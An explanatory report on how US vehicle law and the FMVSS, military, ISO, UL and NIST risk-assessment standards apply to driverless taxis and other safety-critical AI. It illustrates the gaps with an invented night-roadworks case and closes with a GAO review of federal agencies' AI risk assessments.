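# Gaps between US risk assessment standards and the needs of autonomous vehicles and other safety-critical AI

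## The US rules and standards for assessing risk, and the systems they now cover

Risk assessment is the part of safety engineering that examines how a machine could hurt people, how likely that is and how bad the injuries would be. American engineers and regulators developed most of their methods for parts that wear out, software that follows written instructions, and cars with human drivers. They now apply those methods to machines whose behaviour comes partly from training on data. The most familiar example is the driverless taxi, which companies run in Atlanta, Austin, Las Vegas, Los Angeles, Phoenix and other cities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026). Aircraft, medical devices, nuclear plants and weapons raise similar problems.

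An estimated 39,345 people died in US traffic crashes in 2024. A system that drove better than people do could prevent many such deaths, but a worse one installed in thousands of cars would repeat its mistakes in all of them.

### Hazard, likelihood, severity and risk

The basic vocabulary varies little between industries. Yu, Hulse and Irshad (2024), in *Understanding AI Risks in Transportation*, a white paper that the Department of Transportation produced with NASA, use "harm" for damage or injury that actually happens and "hazard" for a condition that could lead to it. A worn brake line is a hazard. So is a camera system that cannot pick out a pedestrian in a dark coat. Severity measures how bad the harm would be. Likelihood can be a probability between 0 and 1, or a rate: the expected number of events per mile, hour or year. Risk combines likelihood with severity, and in its simplest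 form it is a product:

R = P × S

Here P is the probability of the hazard and S is its severity. The Pentagon similarly defines risk as the severity of a mishap combined with the probability that it will occur, according to *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025).

Suppose a car brakes hard for no reason once in 10,000 trips, giving the passenger a bruise worth 1 point on a severity scale. Suppose it also fails to detect a pedestrian once in 10 million trips, at 1,000 points. Under the formula, both hazards carry the same risk of 0.0001 points per trip. But while a large fleet will record many sudden stops within weeks, it may take years to record enough missed pedestrians to check the one-in-10-million figure.

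Engineers call the chance variation from trip to trip aleatory uncertainty. Even someone who knew the true rate could not predict which trip would go wrong. Not knowing the rate itself is epistemic uncertainty, which more evidence could reduce.

A risk assessment usually starts with a list of hazards, which engineers draw up by brainstorming and from experience with earlier machines of the same kind. They then estimate the likelihood and severity of each hazard, often using a risk matrix, a table that assigns a risk level to each combination of likelihood class and severity class. The results guide the choice of remedies, from redesign to a rule against driving in snow. Yu and colleagues add that someone also has to assess the hazards together, since each is only part of the whole system's risk. They also divide the work between design time, when engineers have drawings, prototypes and test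 data, and operation time, when unpredicted events occur.

Learned components, software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by engineers, fit this procedure awkwardly. Safety engineers have often declined to state a failure rate for ordinary software because they regard a bug as a design error that does not occur at random. A learned component does perform statistically, getting some share of its cases wrong, so Yu and colleagues think a failure probability makes sense for it. However, they point out that many of the expected hazards come from inputs that the training data did not contain.

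Assessing the risk a system poses is different from managing an organisation's risks. For example, a robotaxi company that buys more insurance reduces its own financial risk but does not make pedestrians any safer. ISO 31000, an international standard on risk management, deals chiefly with the organisation's risks. Both are part of a safety management system (SMS), an organisation's standing procedures for finding, tracking and reducing safety risks. Good procedures settle who must act when a hazard is found, but someone still has to assess how dangerous it is.

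### Vehicle law

The binding rules for cars go back to the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 (the Safety Act), administered by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation. The text of the Act in NHTSA's *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2013) defines motor vehicle safety as performance that protects the public against "unreasonable risk" of accidents, and of death or injury when accidents happen, but Congress did not define "unreasonable" numerically.

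Under the Act, NHTSA issues the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), which specify how vehicles and their equipment must perform in set tests. There are dozens, covering brake hoses, mirrors, seat belts, airbags, steering columns and much else. The agency credits them with saving 865,706 lives between 1968 and 2019, a figure the Congressional Research Service repeats.

Car manufacturers in the United States self-certify their vehicles, and no federal official approves a new car before it goes on sale. Under the U.S. Code, the manufacturer certifies at delivery that the vehicle meets every applicable standard and attaches a permanent label saying so. It may not certify a vehicle if, using reasonable care, it has reason to know that the certification is false or misleading. In European countries, an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale.

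No FMVSS tests how well an automated driving system (ADS) drives, so a certificate of this kind doesn't cover it. An ADS is the hardware and software that does all the driving, with no human expected to watch the road while it is engaged. A company can therefore take an ordinary car that meets every standard, add an ADS, and put it on the road without any federal assessment of how well the ADS drives. Most driverless deployments so far have used cars modified in this way and kept the steering wheel and pedals. A vehicle without them generally needs an exemption from the standards that assume a driver.

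NHTSA's other main power is over defects. A manufacturer that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it is related to safety must notify the agency and the owners and provide a remedy. NHTSA can also open its own investigations, which generally take 4 to 18 months, and can order a recall after the manufacturer has had a chance to respond. For an ADS, the remedy may be a software update that the company sends over the air.

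Defect law covers more than the standards do. The Act counts defects in "performance" as well as in parts and materials, so dangerous driving by an ADS can be grounds for a recall even where no FMVSS applies. But NHTSA has to find the defect first. In 2021 it issued a Standing General Order requiring companies to report certain crashes involving driving automation. Before then, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), it learned of such crashes haphazardly, from the press, the police or the companies themselves.

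NHTSA also publishes voluntary guidance. Its *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* sets out 12 safety design elements for developers to consider, including cybersecurity and the system's behaviour after a crash. The agency invites companies to describe in writing how they address safety. Thirty-five companies had done so by July 2026, and the public could read 26 of the documents.

### Why a federal standard must be objective

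The U.S. Code requires every FMVSS to be workable, meet a safety need, and be written "in objective terms". The last requirement has proved demanding.

In 1972, after carmakers challenged a rule that would have required them to fit airbags or other automatic protection, a federal appeals court explained what makes a safety test objective. The test must give identical results under identical conditions, and compliance must depend on instrument readings rather than anyone's opinion. The court held that NHTSA may require technology that manufacturers have yet to develop, but it rejected the rule's specification for the crash-test dummy. The specification allowed a very stiff neck or a very flexible one, and the choice changed the forces recorded in the dummy's head. NHTSA had promised not to penalise a manufacturer whose results differed from the agency's only because their dummies differed.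 The court called that promise illusory, because someone at the agency would have to judge what caused the difference.

This strictness makes sense under self-certification. The manufacturer faces legal penalties for a wrong declaration, so it needs to be able to run the government's test and get the same result the government would.

NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), an early notice asking for public comment, lists what a new standard requires: engineering research, a metric, a minimum score on that metric, and precise, repeatable test procedures. The agency thought it might be premature to write a standard for the competence of an automated driving system. It warned that if it chose the wrong metric, developers might optimise the wrong thing and the public might feel safer than it was. In a separate notice on test procedures, NHTSA said it designs test conditions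 to be realistic and "to eliminate or control variables" that would make a test less objective.

Those two aims conflict when a standard covers driving. A brake test suits the method well because it has a fixed speed, a known surface and a measured stopping distance. The method is less suited to a behavioural competency (a driving task that an ADS must be able to perform), such as yielding to an ambulance. Officials could send a vehicle with a siren round a track and measure whether the car pulls over, and the result might repeat perfectly. On a real street, the ambulance may come the wrong way up the road, behind a bus, in rain, while a police officer waves traffic through a red light. Controlling those variables makes the test objective but also removes much of what makes the task hard. An objective driving standard may still be possible, since the agency could specify a great many scenarios.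 In 2026 it announced that it had begun work on ADS performance requirements.

Federal standards leave out most of what a driving examiner would assess, such as choice of speed, gaps in traffic, and behaviour around school buses and emergency scenes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) responds to problems as they arise. On July 8, 2026, it wrote to developers of driverless systems that it had found "a clear pattern" of their vehicles interfering with police and other first responders, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). A carmaker whose brakes fell short of a standard would face a finding of noncompliance. No standard covers interference with first responders, so NHTSA would have to show a safety defect before it could order a recall.

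### The division between Washington and the states

American law has long divided responsibility for road safety between the federal government and the states. NHTSA regulates vehicle safety, while the states license drivers, write and enforce traffic law, inspect vehicles, and set the rules on insurance and liability. Where an FMVSS is in force, a state may keep its own standard on the same aspect of performance only if it is identical to the federal one.

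The split worked because the driver and the vehicle were separate. *Issues in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Deployment* (Canis, 2021), an earlier report for Congress, observed that the two roles merge in a driverless car and that Congress had been unable to agree on how far to change the split. An ADS is equipment that the manufacturer installs, so it falls under NHTSA's authority, but it also does what a licence holder does.

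State driver licensing methods don't transfer easily to autonomous vehicles, either. A short road test is informative about a person because the examiner can assume the candidate already understands a lot, for instance that a child may follow a ball into the street. Software that parks well may still fail to anticipate the child.

No federal standard covers how an ADS drives, so the bar on differing state standards does not apply. By June 2026, 43 states had passed laws on automated vehicles. The laws differ on whether a company may charge for rides, whether it needs a backup driver on board and what permits it must hold. Vincent (2021), in a paper for the energy-security group SAFE, described the result as a "patchwork" of state rules filling the void left by the lack of federal regulation of the automated vehicle's "driver".

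The U.S. Department of Transportation's strategy for 2026 to 2030, *America Leads* (2026), leaves this division in place, according to *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026). It does note that NHTSA may treat an automated vehicle's violation of state traffic law as evidence of a safety defect. That would let the agency use state traffic codes as a rough measure of good driving, though again only after a violation has occurred.

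### Engineering standards

Carmakers also work to technical standards, several of which address software that federal rules do not cover. All of these standards are voluntary for carmakers in the United States. A standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has no legal force here until a law, regulation or contract adopts it, and no FMVSS requires a manufacturer to follow any of the five standards below.

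The Department of Defense wrote MIL-STD-882E, its standard practice for system safety, for the equipment it buys. Contractors must follow it when their contracts require it. Much of the American vocabulary for hazards and mishaps comes from this series of military standards.

ISO 26262, published in 2011 and revised in 2018, is the main safety standard for the electronics in road vehicles. It covers functional safety, meaning protection against hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems, such as a dead sensor, a memory fault or a programming error. In 2022, ISO published a companion standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise without a malfunction. For example, a camera facing a low sun may work as designed and still not show the car ahead. Engineers call this kind of inadequate performance a functional insufficiency. The distinction matters for learned components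 because a neural network can misclassify a wheelchair user without malfunctioning.

ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, deals with AI in road vehicles. Unlike ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, it is mainly about machine learning, and it applies ideas from both earlier standards to software that learns from data. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a type of document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard.

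UL, the American safety organisation once known as Underwriters Laboratories, first issued UL 4600 in 2020 for products that operate without a human driver. Its main requirement is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer chooses how to make the argument, and an assessor looks for flaws in it.

In its 2020 notice, NHTSA considered functional safety, the approach of ISO 21448, and UL 4600 as possible "process measures" for a federal safety framework. In July 2026 the agency was still analysing comments on the notice. Voluntary standards can still have some force. A company that buys parts can require its suppliers to follow ISO 26262 in its contracts. The Safety Act also does not shield a manufacturer from ordinary liability just because it complied with an FMVSS, so a lawyer for an injured pedestrian can ask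 why the company ignored a standard that its competitors follow.

### Guidance from NIST

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, writes technology guidance for government and industry but does not regulate road vehicles. Its Special Publication 800-30 explains how to conduct a risk assessment for information systems, and NIST wrote it primarily for federal agencies' computer security. The assessor considers who might attack a system, what weaknesses they could exploit and what damage would result. Cars now need some of this analysis too. Canis counted more than a dozen routes by which hackers could enter the electronics of even a conventional vehicle, including the tyre-pressure monitor.

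NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is much broader. Congress directed NIST to write it, and it is meant for any organisation that builds or uses AI, from hiring tools to trucks. The framework is voluntary. It groups the work under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage) and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate. It is more a guide to managing an organisation than a method for estimating how often a particular car will fail to detect a particular kind of pedestrian.

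### What a driverless car consists of

SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, a car can steer and keep its distance, but the driver must supervise, so it has no ADS as defined here. At Level 3, the system drives by itself in some conditions, and the person must take over on request. Today's driverless taxis are at Level 4, where nobody in the car needs to be able to drive as long as the car stays within its operational design domain (ODD). The ODD is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which engineers designed the system to work. For example, an ODD might be the surface streets of a single city, up to a certain speed, with no snow.

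An autonomous vehicle senses the road ahead with cameras, radar and usually lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. It works out its own position from satellite positioning, motion sensors and a detailed stored map. Perception software then has to detect any object in the road and identify it. Canis gives the example of telling apart a plastic bag in the wind, a pedestrian and a moving bicycle. Typically, a neural network does this. Engineers don't write rules for what a pedestrian looks like, but show the network a very large number of labelled examples and adjust it until its answers match the labels.

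Prediction software, also learned in many systems, estimates where the object will go next. Planning software picks a path and a speed, and control software turns the plan into steering and braking. This cycle repeats many times a second. Errors in one stage can pass to the next. If perception has labelled a cyclist as a bag, the planning software may keep the vehicle moving, which would be the correct decision given its input.

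In 2020, NHTSA proposed to focus on four functions: sensing, perception, planning and control. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not make rules, replied that these were necessary but not sufficient. It argued that safety also depends on a range of other functions and on how the system interacts with people inside and outside the vehicle.

One such function is the fallback stop. A runtime monitor, a component that checks during operation whether the system is still within the conditions or behaviour assumed safe, may detect fog or a failed sensor. With no driver to take over, the ADS must then stop the car itself. Stopping is often right, but a car that stops in a junction or in front of a fire station creates a new hazard. Yu and colleagues list the stranded vehicle as an unsafe condition in its own right.

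Other parts of the system are away from the car. Remote assistance staff, who may be in another city, respond to requests from the vehicle or suggest a way around an obstacle while the ADS keeps driving. They depend on a mobile network and the vehicle's camera images. Map teams record new lane markings and closed roads. Engineers release software updates that can change how every car in the fleet drives.

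Software updates undercut vehicle law's assumption that a car stays as it was when certified. A manufacturer certifies a car once, at delivery. A brake hose that passed then is the same a year later, but an automated car's driving software may have changed many times. NHTSA encountered this problem when it tried to attach fixed conditions to exempted vehicles, and noted that a small, low-speed deployment can grow to have "entirely different capabilities".

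Autonomous vehicles and other safety-critical AI systems are hard to assess because fatal failures are rare, and many arise in situations that nobody thought to include in training or testing. Assessors therefore have to estimate the likelihood of events that have little or no record.

Risk also changes from second to second, such as when the light fades, a child steps off the kerb or the software's estimate of what is ahead becomes less certain. An assessment that engineers finish before the car enters service can only average over these moments.

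An autonomous driving system includes vehicles, remote staff, maps and networks, often with different companies responsible for different parts. The parts can endanger someone in combination even when each works as intended.

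## What the standards ask for and what they leave out

A road worker holding a stop sign stands at the end of a closed lane after dark. A driverless taxi approaches in the open lane. Its cameras and computers are working, and night driving is within its operational design domain. But few of the images used to train its perception network showed hand-held signs at night. The network labels the worker as a pedestrian clear of the car's path, and the car does not slow down.

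This case and its figures are invented. A company runs 1,000 taxis, and each meets such a worker 20 times a year, for 20,000 encounters across the fleet. The company's engineers guess that a taxi fails to slow once in 1,000 encounters, a rate nobody has measured, which would mean 20 failures a year. They also guess that one failure in 20 ends with the taxi hitting the worker, so the fleet would hit one worker a year. Engineers could assess this hazard with any of four methods from the documents introduced above, and each would give a rather different answer.

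### NIST's method for information systems

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30, 2012) starts with a threat source, which can be one of four types. Adversarial sources are people who attack the system, and the assessor rates their capability, intent and targeting. Accidental sources are mistakes by users and administrators. Environmental sources are disasters and outages beyond the organisation's control. Structural sources are equipment or software that fails through "aging, resource depletion, or other circumstances which exceed expected operating parameters".

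The assessment can therefore continue without an attacker, although the taxi fits none of the other types well. No user made a mistake, there was no disaster, and the company designed the car to drive in the dark, among other conditions. An assessor can still stretch "structural" to cover the case.

The next step is to find the vulnerability, a weakness that the threat source could exploit. In this case, it is the network's poor performance on hand-held signs. Night roadworks would count as a predisposing condition, a circumstance that affects how likely harm is once something starts to go wrong.

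The assessor then rates likelihood and impact. On the guide's sample scales, an accident that happens between 10 and 100 times a year has a High likelihood of occurring, so the 20 failures get that rating. The one-in-20 chance that a failure injures someone is Low. A sample table combines High and Low into a Moderate overall likelihood. Loss of life makes the impact High, and a Moderate likelihood with a High impact gives a Moderate risk.

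Another of the guide's scales gives an odder result, since the taxi's accident would rate at or near Very Low. For threats without an attacker, the assessor also rates the range of effects by how many of the organisation's "cyber resources" (its computers, networks and data) are involved. That works for a flooded data centre, but the taxi's computers all keep running after it hits the worker.

NIST cautions in its guide that risk assessments are often imprecise and depend on the assessor's data and skill. It also lets organisations change the scales and the method for combining them. Two taxi companies could therefore follow the guide faithfully and reach different results from the same facts.

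### The Pentagon's method

MIL-STD-882E has four severity categories, and a death puts the hazard in the highest, Catastrophic. To rate probability, engineers consider the life of a single item. If each taxi lasts five years, the chance that a given taxi hits a worker during its life is:

1 worker a year ÷ 1,000 taxis × 5 years = 0.005

In the standard's sample figures, a probability from 0.001 up to 0.01 is Occasional, and a Catastrophic hazard with that probability is a High risk. If the engineers' guess were ten times too high, and a taxi failed to slow only once in 10,000 encounters, the probability would be 0.0005. That is Remote, and the risk would drop from High to Serious. Within the Pentagon, accepting a High risk requires a more senior official than accepting a Serious one, so who has to sign would depend on an estimate that no one has measured.

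The Pentagon anticipated this difficulty for ordinary software. In the standard, it warns engineers that they cannot base the failure probability of a software function on historical data. Instead, they assign the software to one of five control categories, from 1, for software that acts autonomously with nobody able to intervene in time, to 5, for software with no effect on safety. The taxi's driving software is in category 1. Category and severity together determine the level of rigour, meaning how much analysis and testing the developer must do, and the taxi requires the highest level. The developer must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, then do in-depth safety testing. If it leaves these tasks unfinished, it must record the software's contribution to the risk as High.

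Careful work thus takes the place of a measured failure rate. This is reasonable for written software, since a reviewer reading the instructions for stop signs may notice that nobody provided for one on a pole. A perception network's code mostly multiplies large arrays of numbers, and it would look the same whether or not the network could recognise the worker's sign. What the network has learned is in its trained values, which a reviewer cannot read as instructions.

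In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) similarly argued that the design of a learned model determines how it learns but not what it learns. Her paper, for the security company Trail of Bits, was mainly about general-purpose systems such as GPT-3, but its criticisms apply to the taxi too. She objected to borrowing methods from hardware, such as failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers work out how each part of a machine could fail. Those methods depend on parts failing at random and at known rates, and software bugs do not occur that way.

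She objected to security methods because they are designed to protect a system from its surroundings. Safety engineers try to prevent the system from harming anything around it, including the road worker, so a scale that counts affected computers does not account for the worker's injury.

Khlaaf recommended building on MIL-STD-882E because engineers using it look at the whole system, not only its parts. But she left estimating likelihood outside her paper's scope, and she acknowledged that many of the techniques that give engineers confidence in written software, such as automated code analysis, do not transfer to learned models. Estimating likelihood and applying such techniques are the two approaches 882E provides, so her recommendation is a starting point but does not yet provide a method for the taxi.

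Her view that software failures aren't random is compatible with Yu and colleagues' view that a failure probability makes sense for a learned component, as long as the conditions are stated. Over a fixed mix of streets and lighting, a network misses a certain share of signs, which engineers can measure. But if the network cannot pick out one worker's sign under one street lamp, every taxi that passes may miss it until someone changes the software or the worker moves. A fleet average of one missed sign in 1,000 can therefore hide a few places where the taxis fail almost every time.

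### ISO 26262

Engineers following ISO 26262 give each hazardous event three ratings:

- **Severity** is how bad the injury could be. A death is S3, the highest.
- **Exposure** is how often the car is in the situation. A situation that arises once a month or more is E3, so 20 encounters a year qualify. A private car that met a night worker only a few times a year would get E2.
- **Controllability** is how easily the people involved could avoid the harm. With no driver to brake, the taxi gets C3, the worst rating.

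A table in the standard turns the ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which determines how strictly the company must develop and test the system. The level depends on the sum of the three digits. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total requires only ordinary quality control. The taxi scores 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, which is ASIL C.

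If a supervising driver could easily brake, controllability would improve to C1 and the total would fall to 7, or ASIL A. Removing the driver therefore raises the requirement by two levels, which is sensible. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) applies the ratings in the same way. It gives C3 to the misreading of maliciously altered images because a Level 4 car has no driver to fall back on.

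*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) calls controllability "potentially problematic" for vehicles with nobody at the wheel. If almost every hazard gets C3, the least controllable rating, the rating no longer helps engineers decide which to tackle first. The definition also counts people near the car, so an assessor could give a driverless taxi a better rating because an agile worker might jump clear.

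None of this requires a failure rate for the software, so the engineers don't need to guess one. But the standard may not cover the event at all. According to Koopman and Widen, a hazard in ISO 26262 comes from malfunctioning behaviour, which means a failure or behaviour that departs from the design intent. If the company's specification never mentioned hand-held signs, the taxi did what its designers specified, and there is no malfunction to rate.

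*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) uses potholes to illustrate the same problem. If the specification doesn't require the vehicle to slow for a bad road surface, engineers following ISO 26262 won't look for failures to slow or add protection against them. The paper sets out the procedure BMW used to develop its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Its authors have an interest in showing that existing standards needed a supplement, but anyone can check this criticism against the standard's definitions.

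If the company added a requirement to obey hand-held signs, the missed sign would be a deviation and the ASIL C analysis could go ahead. But ISO 26262 also calls for developers to resolve every error they find, which Werling and colleagues consider the most serious obstacle. For example, no current perception system always meets a requirement to detect any pedestrian within 50 metres and locate them to within one metre. Engineers can improve the network, but with enough testing they will still find a pedestrian it missed.

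### ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800

ISO 21448 applies even when nothing has malfunctioned, so it fits the taxi case better than the other methods do. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) gives a short example analysis of a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars. The same steps work for the road worker case.

The engineers begin with the hazardous behaviour, in this case the taxi driving past a stop sign without slowing down. They then look for the triggering condition, the circumstance that brings the behaviour about, which here is a hand-held sign in the dark. Finally, they identify the functional insufficiency behind it. The network may be technically unable to pick out the sign, or the specification may be incomplete because nobody listed hand-held signs among the things a taxi must obey. In the example by Nolte and colleagues, the specification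 is incomplete because it leaves out the fact that parked cars can hide people.

Based on this analysis, the company could collect more training images of night roadworks, have the car slow down whenever it detects cones, or exclude night roadworks from the operational design domain. Engineers then search for other hazardous scenarios they had not known about, and repeat the process until they judge the remaining risk acceptable.

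If a company excludes night roadworks, the car must still recognise when it has come to them. In a closely related example from Koopman and Widen, a network whose training set contains too few people in yellow clothing may not recognise a construction worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or even as a person. The weakness that made the company exclude roadworks could also keep the car from noticing that it was in them.

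Koopman and Widen also doubt that a search for scenarios can be complete enough before release. Road hazards may have a heavy tail, meaning that there are a great many kinds and each is very rare. If there were 10,000 different oddities and a car met each one once in 10 million miles, it would meet one of them every 1,000 miles on average. A company could find and fix several hundred of them and hardly change that rate. ISO 21448 provides for improvement after release, but Koopman and Widen point out that it still presumes an acceptable level of risk on the first day of service.

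Another gap concerns numbers. For Level 3 and above, ISO 21448 suggests that a company set an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle and break it down into targets for the parts. Werling and colleagues find the standard vague on how to do this, and they offer a simplified example of what it involves. A car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect one. In 1,000 test encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. Allowing for the limited data, their estimated chances of a miss are p₁ = 1/1002, p₂ = 2/1002 and p₃ = 3/1002. The car fails when two or more sensors miss, so if the misses are independent:

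p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

That is about one failure in 90,000 encounters, based on only 1,000 tests. Testing the complete system without looking inside would take around 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate.

The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. Cameras, lidar and radar have different weaknesses, so independence may be a fair first approximation for detecting a person. Having different sensors helps much less with reading the worker's sign. Radar can detect an object but can't read the word "stop", so the company may have to rely on cameras that are all impaired by darkness. People who know how the parts fail have to redo the breakdown for each kind of hazard.

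ISO/PAS 8800 deals with the learned component itself. It applies to models that human knowledge does not completely define, and it covers their data, testing and monitoring throughout the life of the system. It recommends measures including redundancy, robustness tests and adding varied examples to the training data. For the taxi, this could lead to a requirement that the training set include labelled examples of hand-held signs at night, and a performance target that the network miss no more than one such sign in N.

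Werling and colleagues argue that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes engineers have already derived targets such as N from the vehicle's acceptable risk, using ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Nolte and colleagues, who disagree with other critics on much else, also find this link missing. An engineer can consult each document without finding a method for setting N. The BMW procedure sets N using simulation, field data and expert judgement, so it can be done, at least for a car that drives itself only in slow motorway traffic, where it meets far fewer kinds of hazard than a taxi in a city.

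### NIST's AI framework and a profile for traffic signs

In the "measure" section of its AI Risk Management Framework, NIST asks organisations to choose metrics for their most significant AI risks and to test systems in conditions similar to those of actual use. A driverless taxi company, for example, would test its system on hand-held signs at night rather than rely on results from daytime images. NIST also asks organisations to show that a system is safe and can fail safely when it operates beyond the limits of its knowledge, to track risks after release, and to record any risks they can't or won't measure.

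NIST acknowledges in the framework that poorly understood risks are difficult to measure, that agreed and reliable metrics are in short supply, and that laboratory results may not hold in the real world. The framework also lets each organisation set its own tolerance for risk, so a taxi company could decide to accept one injured worker a year, document the decision and still claim to have followed the framework, though a jury might not accept that as a defence.

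A profile applies the framework to a particular use, and one exists for almost exactly this hazard. *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Management Profile for Traffic Sign Recognition* (Carlton and Eshete, 2023) lists 23 risks for automated vehicles at Level 3 and above. One is that the system does not correctly recognise signs held by construction workers. NIST hosts the document on its website, but it is thesis work marked "Version 0.0" and not official guidance.

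The profile scores each risk by adding a likelihood from 1 to 4 to an impact from 1 to 3. The worker's sign gets 2 for likelihood ("possible") and 3 for impact ("major"), a total of 5, which counts as High. In response, engineers are supposed to plan for the situation when they develop the model, and testers are supposed to check it in simulation and in physical tests. This is good advice, but the profile gives no limit on how often the system may miss such a sign and no method for measuring how often it does. The nearest thing to a threshold is a general requirement that the vehicle perform more than ten times better than a human driver, with no unit of measurement.

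The scores are also less reliable than they look. Adding the two numbers gives the same score to an event that is certain but minor (4 + 1) and one that is possible and may kill (2 + 3). Multiplying them, as in the simple risk formula, gives 4 and 6. Carlton and Eshete rate misclassification caused by worn signs, vandalism or environmental conditions as "unlikely". A hand-held sign at night could also fall under that heading, which would lower its likelihood from "possible" to "unlikely". They also rate a privacy breach as "likely" in one table and "possible" in another. Slips are to be expected in a first draft, but these change the results, and no measurements exist to correct them. Under the profile, likelihoods should come from averaged expert opinion, supplemented by test results and experience on the road.

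Some of the remedies also assume a permanent sign or a conventional driver. If a tree hides a sign, the car can check its stored map, but the map won't show where a road worker will be standing. If the system detects an error, it should alert the user with a light and a sound, but the user of a driverless taxi may be asleep in the back seat.

### How much of the problem is AI

Nolte and colleagues argue that many of these difficulties come from driving on public roads rather than from machine learning. Developers cannot foresee everything a car will meet in traffic, whatever software drives it. They also point out that regulators don't agree on what counts as AI. They find the European Union's definition so broad that it could cover any sufficiently complex system of hand-written rules, so a company may struggle to work out which documents apply to it.

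The road worker example gives their argument some support. A car running on hand-written rules would also drive past the worker if nobody had thought of hand-held signs, and the hazard analysis would be the same up to the point where engineers ask why the car didn't slow. Nolte and colleagues therefore recommend doing this part of the analysis once, without reference to the technology, before the separate analyses for broken parts, weak sensors and learned components.

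Their position has limits, most of which they accept. They agree that large networks are opaque, and that small changes in the input can produce large changes in the output. But their worked example involves a missing specification, the kind of failure that machine learning does least to cause. The open road explains why surprises keep coming, but machine learning makes each one harder to diagnose. Even if the specification and the training images both included hand-held signs, the network could still miss one because of the way light falls on it. If the system used written rules, an engineer might be able to trace the error to a line of code and correct it. The usual remedy for a network is more training, followed by tests to see whether the fix worked and whether anything else got worse.

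Pavlitska and colleagues compared nine standards, technical reports and laws with five known limitations of neural networks: poor performance on unfamiliar scenes, heavy demand for computing power, lack of explainability, outputs that defy common sense (such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air), and sensitivity to small changes in the input. In their table, ISO 26262 covers none of the five and UL 4600 covers all of them. They conclude that the documents together do not fully cover the limitations.

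Pavlitska and colleagues also propose combining the hazard analysis of ISO 26262 with the threat analysis of ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity in cars. This might help in the road worker example, where mud on the stop sign is a safety matter and a prankster's sticker is a security matter, but both may trigger the same weakness in the network. Two teams working from separate standards could each miss half of the problem. However, Pavlitska and colleagues state that their risk ratings are their own judgement and are not based on incident data.

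Comparing the texts of standards can show that a topic is missing, but not that anyone was hurt as a result. One company may test how its vehicles respond to hand-held signs at night although no clause requires it, while another may comply with every clause and still have a vehicle hit a worker holding a sign. Finding out whether a missing clause causes harm would require comparing the crash records of companies that follow different standards, or tracing a particular crash to a skipped check that a better standard would have required.

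### What counts as safe

Koopman and Widen go further than the other critics and question the definition of safety. ISO 26262 defines it as the absence of unreasonable risk. In practice, they write, carmakers list the hazards, reduce each one to a reasonable level and then treat the vehicle as safe. The standard does not explicitly require them to add up the remaining risks. If a taxi has 200 hazards that would each injure one person per 100 million miles, each may look tolerable, but together they would injure two people per million miles. UL 4600, by contrast, recommends adding up the risks for the whole system.

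They think even a correct estimate of total risk would leave things out. They imagine automated cars that halve all road deaths but double the number of pedestrians killed. If there had been 100 deaths, 20 of them pedestrians, there would now be 50, 40 of them pedestrians. Measured by total risk, this is a great success, but many people would find it unacceptable. A similar objection applies to cars designed to roll through stop signs on the grounds that a study found this prevents rear-end collisions.

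Some harms also don't appear as hazards of the vehicle. A stranded robotaxi may be in little danger of crashing but still hold up a fire engine. ISO 26262 covers only physical injury caused by malfunctions, so it would not cover a stop that followed the design. The engineers assessing the taxi have the same problem if they make it stop whenever it detects a reflective jacket. Stopping would protect the road worker but might block an ambulance.

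Koopman and Widen would define safety as meeting a set of constraints, of which an acceptable total risk is only one. Others could limit the risk to particular groups or require a vehicle to clear the lane for a fire engine. Koopman and Widen would also count harm to society and damage to property as losses. Engineers would then have to address the stranded robotaxi. But their task would also become open-ended, since someone has to decide whose constraints count and what to do when two conflict. The older definition leaves those decisions to "valid societal moral concepts", which are no easier to turn into a test.

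### Federal agencies' own risk assessments

Federal agencies have also found likelihood the hardest part of an AI risk assessment. An executive order of October 2023 gave nine agencies 90 days to assess the risks of AI in the critical infrastructure they oversee, including transport, energy, water and health care. They produced 17 assessments. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked them against six criteria it drew from federal guidance, including SP 800-30 and the AI Risk Management Framework, and reported the results in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

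| What an assessment should contain | Fully met, out of 17 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| The method used | 15 | Two were partly complete |
| The uses of AI in the sector | 17 | None |
| The potential risks, with threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood and impact | 0 | 16 were partly complete, and only one gave likelihoods |
| The level of each risk | 0 | None measured both likelihood and impact |
| Ways to reduce the risks | 16 | One did not cover this |
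| A link from each remedy to the risk it addresses | 0 | Seven were partly complete and ten did not cover this |

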